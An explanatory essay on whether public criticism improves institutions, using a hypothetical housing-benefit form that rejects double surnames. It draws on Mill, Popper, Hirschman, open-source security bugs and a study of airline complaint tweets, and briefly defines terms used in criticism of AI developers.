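# Public criticism as a way to improve institutions, corporations and AI developers

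## What does it mean to say that public criticism improves institutions?

Public criticism is a reasoned claim, open for anyone to read, that an institution is acting unfairly, wastefully or dangerously. Examples include a newspaper article about a hospital's waiting list and a customer's post about a bank's hidden fees. Defences of free speech often rest partly on the idea that institutions behave better where people can publish such claims. The philosophers John Stuart Mill and Karl Popper gave well-known arguments for this idea, and the economist Albert Hirschman studied how complaints and departures affect organisations in decline. Some people who say that criticism improves institutions mean only that it helps, while others mean that institutions cannot improve without it, or that they need nothing else.

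Suppose a public office pays housing benefit, and people can apply only through its online form. The office doesn't intend to shut anyone out, but the form has a single surname box that accepts only letters. Marta Ruiz Ortega has two surnames, as many people from Spanish-speaking families do. When she types both with a space between them, the form rejects her application because of an "invalid name". If she leaves one out, the name no longer matches her identity card and the application fails a day later.

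### Institutions and the people who object to them

The argument about criticism concerns organisations, and systems of organisations, in which people fill roles that have tasks and rules attached. Governments, companies and universities all fit. These are also the main subject of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions*, though sociologists use the word "institution" more broadly, to include the family and the English language as well as the business corporation. The benefits office is an institution in the narrower sense, and its division into roles helps to explain how a fault can last. A contractor wrote the form, a manager approved it, and the clerks see only the applications that get through. Nobody's job includes looking at the rest, so the office could replace all of these people and still have the same form.

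In Hirschman's terms, someone who is unhappy with an institution can use voice or exit. Voice means trying to change the institution by complaining, arguing or petitioning. Exit means leaving it, by buying elsewhere, resigning, selling shares or moving away. Marta can use voice, but exit is a poor option for her because no other office pays the same benefit. A sanction is any harm that criticism can bring on an institution, such as a lawsuit or the loss of customers, staff or votes. Exit is therefore a sanction when people leave because of criticism they have read.

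Public criticism is one of several forms of voice. Another is private complaint, such as Marta telephoning the office. A sympathetic clerk might enter her details by hand, which would solve her problem, but the form would still reject the next person.

A clerk who reports the rejected applications is a whistleblower. Near and Miceli (1985) gave the standard definition in *Organizational Dissidence*, where whistleblowers are current or former members of an organisation who disclose illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under their employer's control to someone, inside or outside the organisation, who may be able to act. The clerk is also a public critic if they take the evidence to a newspaper, but not if they go quietly to an inspector. Marta is not a whistleblower because she never worked at the office.

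An audit is an examination by someone with a mandate, usually with access to records that outsiders lack. An auditor could count every rejected application. But auditors must be appointed, they answer only the questions in their mandate, and they may report in confidence. Protesters press a demand through numbers or disruption. A crowd outside the office might get the form changed without giving any reason that others could check, though protesters often publish their reasons too.

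Criticism also needs a target. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) distinguishes a grievance from grumbling about the weather or inflation. People with a grievance hold someone at fault and believe something could be done. A public critic takes up a grievance, their own or someone else's, and gives readers reasons for it.

### What counts as an improvement

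An institution can improve by wasting less, treating people more fairly or becoming less dangerous. These goals correspond to three families of values that Hood (1991), in *A Public Management for All Seasons?*, found in debates about how to run public services. In the first, the goal is frugality, and failure means waste. In the second, the goals are honesty and fairness, and failure means bias or abuse of office. In the third, the goal is resilience, and failure means breakdown or catastrophe.

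The goals often go together. Dishonesty frequently creates waste, as Hood points out, and sometimes leads to disaster. But the goals call for different designs. A frugal organisation trims the spare capacity that a resilient one keeps for a crisis. Frugality favours fixed targets and control by measured output, while fairness favours control over how officials reach their decisions. Hood hypothesises that one arrangement can often serve two of the three families, but can hardly serve all three equally well on any one point of design, and probably cannot do so on every point.

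The benefits office would soon run into this problem. It could have a clerk review every rejected application, which is fairer to people like Marta but costs more. It could stop checking names against identity cards, which saves money and is fair to her but lets more false claims through. It might pay for the clerks by ending paper applications, but then nobody could apply when the website fails. So a critic can be right about the unfairness even if fixing it makes the office worse in another way. Researchers who find an "improvement" after criticism need to specify which of the three kinds they measured, and ideally what happened to the other two.

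### Seven steps from a fault to a repair

Seven things have to happen for Marta's rejection to lead to a working form. A fact becomes visible, someone notices it, someone makes the argument, an audience listens, the office faces consequences, the office changes, and someone checks the change. The process can stop at any of these steps.

The first issue is visibility. Each rejected applicant sees one error message and has no way of knowing that others got the same one. If the office keeps no log of failed applications, even a determined critic will find no record of the pattern.

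Suppose instead that the office publishes a monthly table of rejections by error code. Someone still has to recognize "invalid name" as a fault in the form rather than carelessness by applicants. Felstiner and colleagues call this recognition "naming" and suspect that it matters more than anything that happens later. Their example is asbestosis, a lung disease. Shipyard workers used to take it for granted that ten years of installing insulation would leave them short of breath. The disease became a basis for compensation only when they began to see their condition as a problem. Felstiner and colleagues concede that their suspicion is hard to test, because a researcher would have to find people who are ill without knowing it, and asking about symptoms may make them aware of the illness.

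A person who has noticed the fault may also say nothing in public. Marta might blame the form and tell only her sister. According to Felstiner and colleagues, most injuries drop out at these early stages because people do not notice the harm, blame no one for it, or complain only to friends. Whether people speak up also depends partly on whether they expect it to help. Near and Miceli cite a 1981 survey that asked United States federal employees about reporting wrongdoing. About 80% of respondents put the prospect of the report doing some good among their two most important motives, and about 40% named protection from retaliation. The survey covered staff, not members of the public, and respondents may have misjudged what would motivate them. Still, if applicants reason the same way, an office known for ignoring its critics will hear from fewer of them.

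Then people have to read the criticism. Marta may post a clear account with screenshots that only eleven people see, or a local reporter may pick it up and find forty more applicants with the same story. In *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases*, Hammerslev and colleagues reviewed 572 articles that use or cite the work of Felstiner and colleagues, and identified the involvement of audiences as one of the particularly important elements in whether a problem grows into a legal dispute. Audiences matter even more for public criticism, because a critic with no power over the office can influence it only through other people.

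Attention may have no consequences for the office, however, because its applicants cannot go elsewhere. The office faces consequences when a councillor starts to fear losing votes, a lawyer brings a discrimination claim, or the head of the office has to explain the form on television. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, counts an appearance before the cameras as a consequence in itself, alongside fines and disciplinary measures. He defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Marta's post does not create such a relationship, because the office has no duty to answer her, but a council committee that reads the post can create one by summoning the head of the office.

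Under pressure, the office might repair the form, or it might apologise and put a statement about diversity on its home page without changing the form. The second response is symbolic compliance, in which an institution changes what it says or displays but not what it does. The two responses can look much the same from outside for months.

So someone has to check the form by sending in a test application with two surnames. Marta has little reason to do it if a clerk has already approved her claim by hand, and the reporter has moved on to another story. If nobody tests the form, the next software update can bring the fault back while the announcement of the repair stays on the website.

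Losses compound over a sequence like this. If four in five of the faults that reached each step got past it, only about one in five would get past all seven (0.8 to the seventh power is 0.21). The four-in-five rate is made up, and real cases are less orderly, since a reporter's interest can lead back to the discovery of new facts. But the arithmetic shows why a society with plenty of free speech could still leave many faults unrepaired.

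### What "from anyone" means

The argument usually adds that anyone may criticize, whether or not they hold office, have expertise or are members of the institution. Marta need not be a programmer, a lawyer or a citizen of the town. International law largely protects this openness. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011), which interprets the free-expression article of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, tells states not to prohibit criticism of institutions such as the army or the administration. A state may still restrict speech by law to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, or public health or morals, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate.

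A right to speak does not include a right to be believed or obeyed. It does not even include a right to an official's attention, at least under the United States constitution. Under a Minnesota law, public colleges held formal "meet and confer" sessions on policy only with the representative that the teaching staff had chosen, in this case a faculty association. Twenty instructors who did not belong to the association sued, and in *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984) the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them. The instructors were free to express their views, and staff frequently sent theirs to the administration, but the constitution did not oblige policymakers to listen or respond. The court's practical reason was that government makes so many decisions, affecting so many people, that a duty to hear everyone would probably bring it to a halt. Legislatures can still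 create narrower duties by statute, for example by requiring an agency to take comments before it adopts a rule.

Letting anyone post criticism therefore removes one obstacle to making the argument, but secures little else in the seven-step process. An applicant who claims that the form reads her mind has the same right to post as Marta, so readers have to tell the two apart by their reasons and evidence. Having the same right also doesn't mean that people will use it equally. Felstiner and colleagues suspected that social inequality already shapes who perceives an injury and who pursues it, so better access to the courts may mostly benefit people who had already got that far. The same could be true of a complaints page, since the applicants whom the form hurts most may be recent arrivals with little time and no following online.

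### Helps, necessary, enough

The weakest version of the claim is that institutions that face public criticism do better, on average, than they would have done without it. To test this, a researcher needs a comparison group. For example, they could publish applicants' complaints about twenty of forty benefits offices, chosen at random, and later send test applications to all forty. Success stories are not enough, because they leave out the offices that ignored their critics and don't show whether the others would have improved anyway. The test also has to count harm, such as staff time lost to baseless accusations.

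A stronger version of the claim is that public criticism is necessary for institutions to improve. The Human Rights Committee takes a similar view when it calls freedom of expression "a necessary condition" for transparency and accountability, which it considers essential to human rights, but it is interpreting a treaty and reports no measurements. Public criticism is not necessary to fix every fault. For example, a tester inside the office might discover that a form rejects names containing a space and fix it before anyone complains. The version worth testing is that some important faults persist wherever people cannot criticise in public, even where auditors, inspectors and internal complaint channels are at work. Evidence for this would have to come from places or periods that had those other channels but no public criticism.

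The strongest version of the claim is that criticism and the sanctions that follow from it are enough to make an institution fix a fault, with no regulator to inspect it and no official to order the repair. Defenders of this view would need to show that well-founded criticism reliably gets results where nobody holds such powers. A few successes would not establish that, and each sound, widely read criticism that an institution outlasts without changing is evidence against it. An arrangement Bovens describes gives some reason to doubt the claim. Ombudsmen and many audit offices can expose waste and suggest improvements but usually cannot enforce them, so parliament has to press the minister, who then presses the head of the agency. Yet Bovens also observes that ombudsmen without formal powers can be very effective at getting people redress, so a critic's lack of power to compel change does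 not show that the criticism will fail.

### The vocabulary of AI companies

People make the same three claims about frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Much of what outsiders know about a new model comes from its system card, which the developer publishes with the model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Critics can also compare a developer's conduct with its safety framework, a published policy on how it will test its models for catastrophic risks and respond to them. In a third-party audit, an outside body examines a developer's claims, often with access to non-public information. In the benefits office, the nearest equivalents would be a published report on how the form performed in testing, a written promise about how the office handles errors, and an outside examiner with access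 to the rejected applications.

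## Why would outsiders find faults that insiders miss?

The clerks at the benefits office see only the applications that get through, which explains how one fault stayed hidden from them. The case for public criticism needs a more general reason to expect that outsiders will find faults that insiders have missed. The usual argument runs like this:

1. The people who run an institution can be wrong about what it does.
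2. Many of their mistakes show only in the institution's effects on other people.
3. Those people know things about the effects that nobody inside knows.
4. Readers can often check a claim about a fault without trusting the person who made it.
5. So an institution that anyone may criticise will learn of faults it would otherwise have missed.

This argument is about faults that insiders don't know of. Insiders may also know of a fault and keep quiet, or hear of one and do nothing, but those are problems of motive.

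### Mill on silenced opinions

Mill gave the best-known defence of the idea that people in authority should expect to be wrong. In the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), he argues that silencing an opinion does damage whether the opinion is true, partly true or false.

If a silenced opinion is true, society loses the chance to correct an error. The people who silence it may be certain that it is false, but Mill replies that they are treating their certainty as infallibility. He considers the objection that governments have to act on beliefs that might be mistaken, or they could never levy a tax. He answers that people may act on a belief that has survived open attack, but may not assume it is true in order to prevent the attack. By this standard, the benefits office can keep using its form while people argue about it, but if it deletes their complaints, it loses its grounds for thinking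 the form works.

Mill thought that opposing sides more often each have part of the truth than one side has all of it. Suppose Marta says that the office set out to exclude Spanish families, when its form excludes them unintentionally. If the office dismissed her whole complaint because she was wrong about the motive, it would keep a broken form.

Even a false opinion can be useful, because people who never have to defend a true belief forget the reasons for it. If an applicant wrongly claimed that checking names against identity cards catches no fraud, someone at the office would have to find the figures, and might be able to explain for the first time in years what the check is for.

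Mill's argument shows what we can lose by silencing an opinion, but not how often the silenced opinion turns out to be right. He also rejected the idea that truth always defeats persecution. He claimed only that people will generally rediscover a suppressed truth in the course of ages, which is too slow to help someone waiting for housing benefit.

### Popper on policies as guesses

Popper came to the subject from the philosophy of science. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that all knowledge, including knowledge of society, is conjectural, and that people make progress by finding and removing errors. On this view, a policy is a guess about what will happen if officials do something. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper recommended "piecemeal social engineering", which means changing one institution at a time, watching the results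 and adjusting. If a government remakes many institutions at once, nobody can tell which change caused which effect. The method also assumes that mistakes can be undone, which is not always true.

An office that relies on statistics instead of listening to critics can miss some of a reform's effects. Popper thought that every reform has effects its designers did not intend, partly because people do not behave as the design assumes, and designers seldom collect statistics on effects they have not thought of. Suppose the benefits office introduced its online form to shorten processing times, and the times fell. The reform worked by the office's own measure, but Marta's complaint is about something nobody had decided to count. Popper concluded that authoritarian governments handicap themselves, because their hostility to public criticism deprives them of information about the effects of their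 policies.

Alexander (2024), in *We can work it out*, illustrates the problem with examples from Soviet central planning. If the plan for an area called for 1,000 coffins and only 800 people died, the funeral directors still had to make the other 200. They could see the waste, but the plan didn't let them act on their own judgement. Another of Alexander's examples fits Popper's argument less well. Planners judged factories by how much raw material they used, so the factories made chandeliers so heavy that they were at risk of pulling out of the ceiling. By 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was complaining about the chandeliers himself, so the problem was what the plan rewarded rather than a lack of information. Soviet planning also lacked competitive markets, which Alexander thinks would have done some of the planners' tasks better, so its failures cannot show how much harm came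 from the lack of criticism.

Alexander accepts Popper's doubts about redesigning a whole society but thinks he overlooked a middle course. Some problems are so entangled that solving one makes another worse, so reformers have to consider them together. This limits what a critic can recommend. Marta may not know that accepting spaces in names would break the identity check, but she can still report that the form rejects her. Popper gave citizens a similar role. He took a motto from the Athenian statesman Pericles, who said that only a few people may originate a policy but "we are all able to judge it".

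### What the people affected know

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that much useful knowledge never reaches a central planner, because it concerns particular circumstances of time and place and each person holds only a little of it. He was defending markets, where prices can convey such knowledge. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and buyers use less of it without anyone having to explain why. A benefits office has no prices to convey what its applicants know, so they have to put it into words.

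Writing about government in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), the philosopher John Dewey said that the person wearing a shoe knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker is the best judge of how to fix it.

*Participatory Exclusions, Community Forestry, and Gender* (Agarwal, 2001) describes groups that villagers formed to manage local forests in parts of India and Nepal. Men made most of the decisions, although women collected much of the firewood. Some groups banned firewood collection altogether, so women had to walk much further for fuel or break the rules. Some bans stayed in place after the forest had recovered enough to supply some wood. The women knew from daily work what hardship the bans caused, but the groups had few ways to learn this from them.

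People affected by an institution do not always know what is wrong, however. The shipyard workers with asbestosis took their breathlessness for granted for years. Staff also know things that applicants do not, such as how many false claims the identity check stops. The argument therefore depends only on each side knowing something the other does not.

### When the speaker matters

Marta might write in her post that the form rejects two surnames typed with a space between them. Anyone can try this, and the result does not depend on whether Marta is honest, clever or bitter. Popper thought that science owes its objectivity to checks of this sort. In a passage reproduced in Idiolect's *Popper on scientific objectivity* (2016), he calls an experience "public" if everybody who takes the trouble can repeat it. On this view, scientists do not have to be impartial, because their rivals will test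 what they say. Likewise, an argument whose premises readers can check is equally good whether it comes from a professor, a competitor or a crank.

Now suppose Marta writes that a clerk told her by phone that the office deletes foreign names on purpose. Readers can't repeat the call, so they have to rely on her word, and it is fair to ask how she knows and what she stands to gain. How much her word should change their minds depends on how much more likely she would be to say this if it were true than if it were false. A careful witness might report such a call 90% of the time if it had happened and 10% of the time if it hadn't, so their report multiplies the odds that it happened by nine. A company that wants to sell the office a new form might call the old one broken 95% of the time if it is and 90% of the time if it isn't, so its word multiplies the odds by only about 1.06. The company's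 interest makes its testimony nearly worthless, but if it publishes a test that anyone can run, that test is as good as Marta's. People with something to gain may also search harder for faults than anyone else.

Expertise matters when readers cannot follow the evidence. Shearmur (2023), in *Popper's Open Society and Its Problems*, thinks Popper neglected this. Experts are fallible, but some theories have survived criticism better than others, and these may imply that a popular demand cannot be met unless other arrangements change. Most citizens are badly placed to judge such theories. Shearmur therefore recommends critical deference. Anyone may challenge the experts, but it is rash to ignore the constraint until someone produces a good argument against their view. He even suggests that institutions should disregard demands that conflict with the best current knowledge unless the people making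 them can contest that knowledge.

That last step is risky for the knowledge argument because someone has to decide what counts as a good challenge, and the institution's own experts are the obvious candidates. Marta should give some weight to an engineer who says that the identity database cannot handle spaces, but she has no reason to defer to the engineer about whether the form rejected her.

### Numbers and variety

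A simple calculation shows why letting anyone criticise could make such a difference. Suppose that each person who deals with the office has a probability *p* of noticing a particular fault, and that one person's success or failure has no bearing on another's. The chance that a given person misses the fault is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* people miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one person notices is therefore:

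1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each person, whether on staff or outside, has an independent 1% chance of finding a fault, ten members of staff have a 9.6% chance of finding it between them, while 500 outsiders have a 99.3% chance.

The calculation uses the same *p* for staff and outsiders, which is often wrong because staff have records, training and time. If each of the ten staff had about a 40% chance of noticing the fault, together they would be as likely to find it as the 500 outsiders. So a few competent auditors may be enough to find a fault that is plain in the files. Outsiders have the advantage with faults that staff are badly placed to see.

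The assumption that people notice faults independently is a bigger problem. Suppose that nobody in either group can see 30% of the faults. Perhaps everyone in both groups reads the language of the form easily, so nobody notices the sentences that confuse people who don't. The outsiders' chance of finding a fault picked at random falls to about 70%, and the staff's to under 7%. Doubling the number of outsiders to 1,000 adds only half a percentage point, while adding just fifty people who can see the hidden faults, each with the same 1% chance of noticing any one of them, raises the overall figure to about 81%.

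These figures are invented, but the pattern holds for any blind spot that a whole group shares. Adding critics of the same sort helps the group find more of the faults it is able to see, but only different critics can find the rest. People who all get their opinions from the same newspaper will look for the same faults, so 500 of them may notice little more than one would. More critics also make more mistaken complaints, which someone has to sort from the good ones.

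### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

An institution might try to get this variety without outsiders by appointing a devil's advocate, a member of staff told to argue against its plans. Mill wanted people to hear opposing arguments from those who actually believe them, but he also said that where a truth has no opponents, its defenders should imagine some and give them the best arguments a devil's advocate could find.

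The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared devil's advocates with sincere dissenters in experiments on small groups. In *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Connell and colleagues found that people who heard a devil's advocate tended to think of further reasons for the view they already held. A sincere dissenter was better at getting them to consider both sides. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers varied what the group knew about the advocate's real opinion. Sincere dissenters prompted more and better solutions than any of the three kinds of advocate, including one who actually held the view they had been told to defend.

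In *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found a similar difference among 201 employees and managers from companies and public bodies. They put the participants into groups of three. In some groups all three members preferred the same option at the start, while in others one member disagreed. Some groups of each type also used a devil's advocate. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already favour, and real disagreement reduced this bias more than the devil's advocate did.

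A later experiment bears on Mill's claim that even mistaken opinions are useful. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates. They divided the facts so that no member could identify the best candidate alone, but the group could by pooling them. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite hardly ever chose the best candidate. Groups that began in disagreement did significantly better, even when every member's first choice was wrong, and better still when one member had favoured the best candidate from the start.

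These experiments support two parts of the knowledge argument, that people hold different pieces of the evidence and that disagreement helps bring the pieces together. They are weaker evidence about public criticism. The dissenters were in the same discussion as the people they disagreed with, who could hardly avoid hearing them, whereas Marta has to get the office's attention first. The researchers also measured thoughts, searches and choices over a short session, not whether an institution repaired a fault. Devil's advocates can still help. *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (Schwenk, 1990) combined earlier experiments and found that groups and individuals decided better with a devil's advocate than with an expert's recommendation alone. An office with no critics could reasonably appoint a devil's advocate, but it should not expect one to contribute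 everything a sincere opponent would.

### Many eyes on open-source software

Open-source software is close to an ideal case for this argument. Anyone can read the code, and anyone who finds a bug can usually show others how to reproduce it, so nobody has to trust the person who reports it. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997), the programmer Eric Raymond summed up the hope as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that with enough testers and developers, almost every problem will soon be obvious to somebody.

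Some serious bugs have lasted for years in spite of this. OpenSSL is a free program that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. In March 2012 its developers released a version that answered certain messages without checking that their stated length was correct. An attacker could send a short message labelled as a long one and receive up to 64 kilobytes of the server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. The bug, called Heartbleed, became public only in April 2014. Later that year a researcher found Shellshock, a flaw in Bash, a program that runs typed commands on many computers. The flaw had been there for about 25 years. Cook (2016), a Linux developer, calculated in *Security bug lifetime* that security bugs in the core of the Linux operating system had lasted about five years on average before anyone fixed them.

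The detection formula helps explain why. Its *n* is the number of people who look, and millions of people used OpenSSL without ever opening its code. Raymond's reasoning works well for a bug that crashes a program, because users run into it and complain. But users couldn't notice Heartbleed this way, because it let a server leak its secrets while everything appeared to work. Specialists eventually found it, with a Google engineer and a team at the security company Codenomicon working independently.

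Meneely and Williams (2009), in *Secure Open Source Collaboration*, studied a version of the Linux core and found that files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to contain a security flaw as files changed by fewer. The result is evidence against a simple rule that more people make a program safer, although the busiest files may have been the most complicated to begin with, and changing code is different from reviewing it.

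An outsider also caught an attack on XZ Utils that insiders had missed. XZ Utils is a set of tools for compressing data that many Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan worked on it for more than two years, won its maintainer's trust, and in early 2024 added a hidden way to break into other people's computers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who had no part in running the project, exposed it about five weeks after the first affected release. He was measuring the speed of something else when he noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. He could trace the delay to its source because the software was open for him to inspect.

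The long-lived bugs refute the claim that enough eyes make *all* bugs shallow, but they do not show that closed software does better. In 2020 the security company Check Point reported a 17-year-old flaw in Microsoft's Windows DNS Server, which is not open source. A fair test would have to count the faults that nobody has found yet in similar open and closed programs, which is hard to do. The cases do support the weaker claim that permission to look helps only when somebody with the right skills has a reason to look.

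### Where would anyone be heard?

Popper modelled his open society on the scientific community he had seen at work in Vienna and Central Europe, according to Oregon State University's *The Republic of Science and Popper's Open Society*. Scientists have journals, conferences and colleagues who know how to test a claim, while an applicant for housing benefit has none of these. Shearmur objects that Popper invites criticism from everybody without saying where it should happen, and that the institutions of Western democracies do not seem able to provide a place for it. Letting more people take part may not help. Shearmur draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that the public sphere lost much of its capacity to judge ideas on their merits as it opened to more people. Ribeiro (2014), in *Karl Popper's Influence On Contemporary Argumentation Theory*, similarly finds that Popper does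 not go into how people should challenge and refute claims outside science.

Popper did connect reason with institutions. *The Ethical Roots of Karl Popper's Epistemology* (Artigas, 1997) quotes him as saying that rationalism involves the other person's "right to be heard" and a recognition that freedom needs social institutions to protect it. But as the Minnesota instructors learned, people whose freedom to speak is protected may still find that no one listens.

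A better reply starts from Shearmur's own remedy, which is to build the missing forums deliberately and improve them piecemeal, as Popper proposed. People can try out a forum like any other policy and see whether it works, for instance by publishing complaints about some benefits offices and not others. Open-source projects already have something close to such a forum in their public bug lists, where a stranger can describe a problem and a developer can try to reproduce it.

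This reply keeps the knowledge argument but makes it conditional. Outsiders can supply knowledge that insiders lack if there is somewhere to bring it and someone there who can test it. On this view, free speech does not create such a place by itself. Shearmur wants ordinary people to get answers to their questions and help putting their concerns in a form officials can respond to. For Marta, that might mean a complaints page with fields for what she typed and the error message she saw, and a clerk whose job is to type the same thing in again.

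## Why would an institution act on criticism it would rather ignore?

Suppose a clerk types in Marta's two surnames, gets the same error message and tells the manager. The office now knows its form is faulty but may still not fix it. Fixing it would take money and staff time, the manager who approved the form would have to admit a mistake, and the people who suffer from the fault don't work there. The people in charge need a motive to act. They may fear what will happen if they don't, or they may simply want the form to work.

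### Hirschman on leaving and complaining

Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) starts from the idea that any organisation, even a firm with plenty of competitors, can get worse for avoidable reasons. He asked how managers find out about the decline and what makes them correct it. He argued that managers learn something different when people leave (exit) than when they complain (voice).

Managers see exit in the figures, as fewer pupils or lower sales. Leaving takes little effort, but people who leave don't have to say why, so managers learn that something is wrong without learning what. Parents who complain to the head teacher can explain that the class has had no maths teacher since October, which a count of departures would not show.

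Hirschman thought exit works best when some customers leave quickly and others are slow to react. The departures warn the managers, and revenue from the customers who stay pays for the recovery. If everyone left at once, the firm would go bankrupt before it could fix anything. Exit also fails when all the firms in a market are equally bad, because they can keep swapping unhappy customers without any of them losing business overall.

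People who can easily leave an institution have less reason to complain, but managers take more notice of complaints from people who might leave. So complaints may have little effect when they come from people who have nowhere else to go, even though those people most need to be heard.

Hirschman became interested in the subject because the Nigerian railway performed badly even as it lost freight to lorries. The state covered the railway's losses, so the lost revenue did not greatly worry its managers, and the customers who would have complained most forcefully were the first to switch to lorries. Hirschman called such an organisation a lazy monopoly. Its managers would rather be left alone than improve the service, and a little competition suits them because it takes away their most troublesome customers. The benefits office could gain in the same way if the next town had a working form,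 since the applicants best able to write to a newspaper might also be the best able to move.

In Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, loyalty is an attachment that keeps people from leaving straight away. While they stay, they have a reason to complain, and the institution has some reason to act on their complaints because they may eventually leave.

Gehlbach, in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, turned these ideas into a game between an organisation's leaders and its members. Leaders can prevent a costly exit by changing their policy, and voice gives members a share of what everyone saves when nobody leaves. Suppose that replacing a hospital's nurses would cost €1 million more than the better rota that would keep them. Nurses with no say might get a rota just good enough to stop them resigning, while nurses with a say could bargain for part of the €1 million. Voice also takes effort,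 so members have to decide whether their share is worth it.

### When a repair is worth the money

The choice facing a reluctant institution can be written as a simple condition. Let *R* be the cost of repairing a fault and *L* the loss the institution would suffer if criticism took hold, meaning that people with power over the institution acted on it. Let *q* be the probability that this happens. An institution that cares only about its own costs, and expects a repair to remove the danger, will repair the fault if:

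*R* < *q* × *L*

Suppose that accepting surnames with spaces would also require rebuilding the identity check, at a total cost of €2 million. If a court took up the applicants' case, the office would owe €50 million in back payments and legal costs. At a 3% chance of this, the expected loss is €1.5 million, so the office does nothing. At 10%, the expected loss is €5 million, so the office repairs the form. Repair becomes the less expensive choice once the chance exceeds 4%. Critics can therefore get the form repaired by raising the chance from 3% to 10%, even though such a case would still be unlikely.

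The condition doesn't include the harm to applicants. Even if the fault costs them €30 million in missed payments, the office will ignore it when *q* is 3%. It would also spend €2 million to fix a fault that hurts almost nobody if it might cause a big enough scandal. Criticism backed by sanctions directs an institution's effort to the faults that could embarrass it or cost it the most, which may not be the most harmful ones.

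The office may also have cheaper options than repair. Suppose *q* is 10%, and the office can reduce it to 3% by publishing an apology and a diversity statement for €100,000. Its expected cost is then €1.6 million, including the remaining risk, compared with €2 million for the repair. The office will choose symbolic compliance, even though the original threat was large enough to justify the repair. A published test showing that the form still rejects two surnames might raise *q* again.

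The person who decides whether to act on criticism may not bear the losses from ignoring it. A manager who retires next year will have left before any lawsuit reaches court, and the managers of the Nigerian railway could rely on the state to cover its losses. In such cases the relevant *L* is what the decision-maker personally stands to lose, which could be a promotion or nothing at all.

None of this matters if the managers didn't know about the fault and want it fixed. The complaint then works as information, without any threat. Most real managers probably fall somewhere in between, and the condition can allow for this by adding *V*, the amount they would willingly spend on the repair for its own sake:

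*R* < *V* + *q* × *L*

If the office's managers are willing to spend €600,000 to treat applicants fairly, a 3% chance of a lawsuit is enough to make the €2 million repair worthwhile to them.

Firms sometimes have commercial reasons to want complaints. *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) cites models by Fornell and Wernerfelt in which firms make complaining easier because they cannot otherwise see their failures. It also cites research by Abrahams and colleagues, who used social media posts to find vehicle defects, which is information a carmaker might pay for.

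If managers only lack information, a private message should work as well as a public one. But if they are weighing a threat, a public message should work better, because other people can act on it. A later experiment on pollution complaints in China compared private and public messages directly.

### Four million tweets about airlines

Because easy exit has these two opposite effects on voice, Hirschman left it unclear whether people would complain more or less when a firm has few competitors. Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman tried to settle this with a model in which voice is part of a continuing bargain between a firm and its customer.

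In the model, several firms sell the same service, and customers only slightly prefer the firm they used last. If the firm is an airline, the service on each flight falls short with probability *s*. The customer can complain, which takes an amount of time and trouble *C*, and the airline can offer a concession, such as a voucher. The customer then stays or leaves. They cannot put this bargain in a contract, because both know that the service was poor but neither could prove it to a court.

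If the customer were never going to fly again, the airline would have no reason to offer anything, and the customer would have no reason to complain. Repeated flights change this. The customer can plan to leave for good if a complaint gets no concession, and the airline will honour the bargain as long as the concession costs less than the future profit from keeping the customer. The customer, in turn, will complain only if the concession is worth at least the trouble. A bargain that satisfies both is possible if:

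*C* ≤ δ(*p* − *c*) / (1 − δ(1 − *s*))

Here *p* is the fare, *c* is the cost of carrying the passenger, and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the next flight matters compared with this one. If δ is 0.9 and service fails on one flight in ten, the right-hand side is about 4.7 times the airline's margin on a ticket. An airline with a $20 margin can then credibly promise a concession of up to about $95, while an airline with a $2 margin cannot credibly promise more than $10. If a customer needs at least $15 to make complaining worth the trouble, only the first airline will get a complaint.

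An airline with few rivals can charge more, so it has more to lose when a customer leaves. The model therefore predicts more voice in markets that a few firms dominate. The prediction can fail at both extremes. With very many competitors, the profit margin disappears, and keeping a customer isn't worth the price of a voucher. A complete monopolist earns plenty from each customer but has little reason to respond to complaints, because it knows that anyone who leaves will come "crawling back", as Gans and colleagues put it.

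To test the prediction, Gans and colleagues bought every tweet that mentioned one of the seven largest US airlines between August 2012 and July 2014. They removed retweets and tweets about unrelated subjects, such as Manchester United and the American Airlines Arena, which left about 4 million. They could link about 1.4 million tweets to a city, usually through the location in the user's profile. For each airline in each city, they compared the daily number of tweets with the number of flights that were cancelled or left more than 15 minutes late.

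Dominant airlines might offer worse service, which would produce more complaints even if dominance had no effect on people's willingness to complain. To account for this, the study compares an airline's bad days in a city with its better days in the same city. It also controls for anything that affected all the airlines in a city on a given day, such as a snowstorm.

People tweeted more about an airline on days when more of its flights were late or cancelled. The increase was clearest for negative tweets and for tweets about punctuality. It was also larger in cities where the airline ran a large share of the flights, as the model predicted. The journal version, *Exit, Tweets, and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2021), has the same main result.

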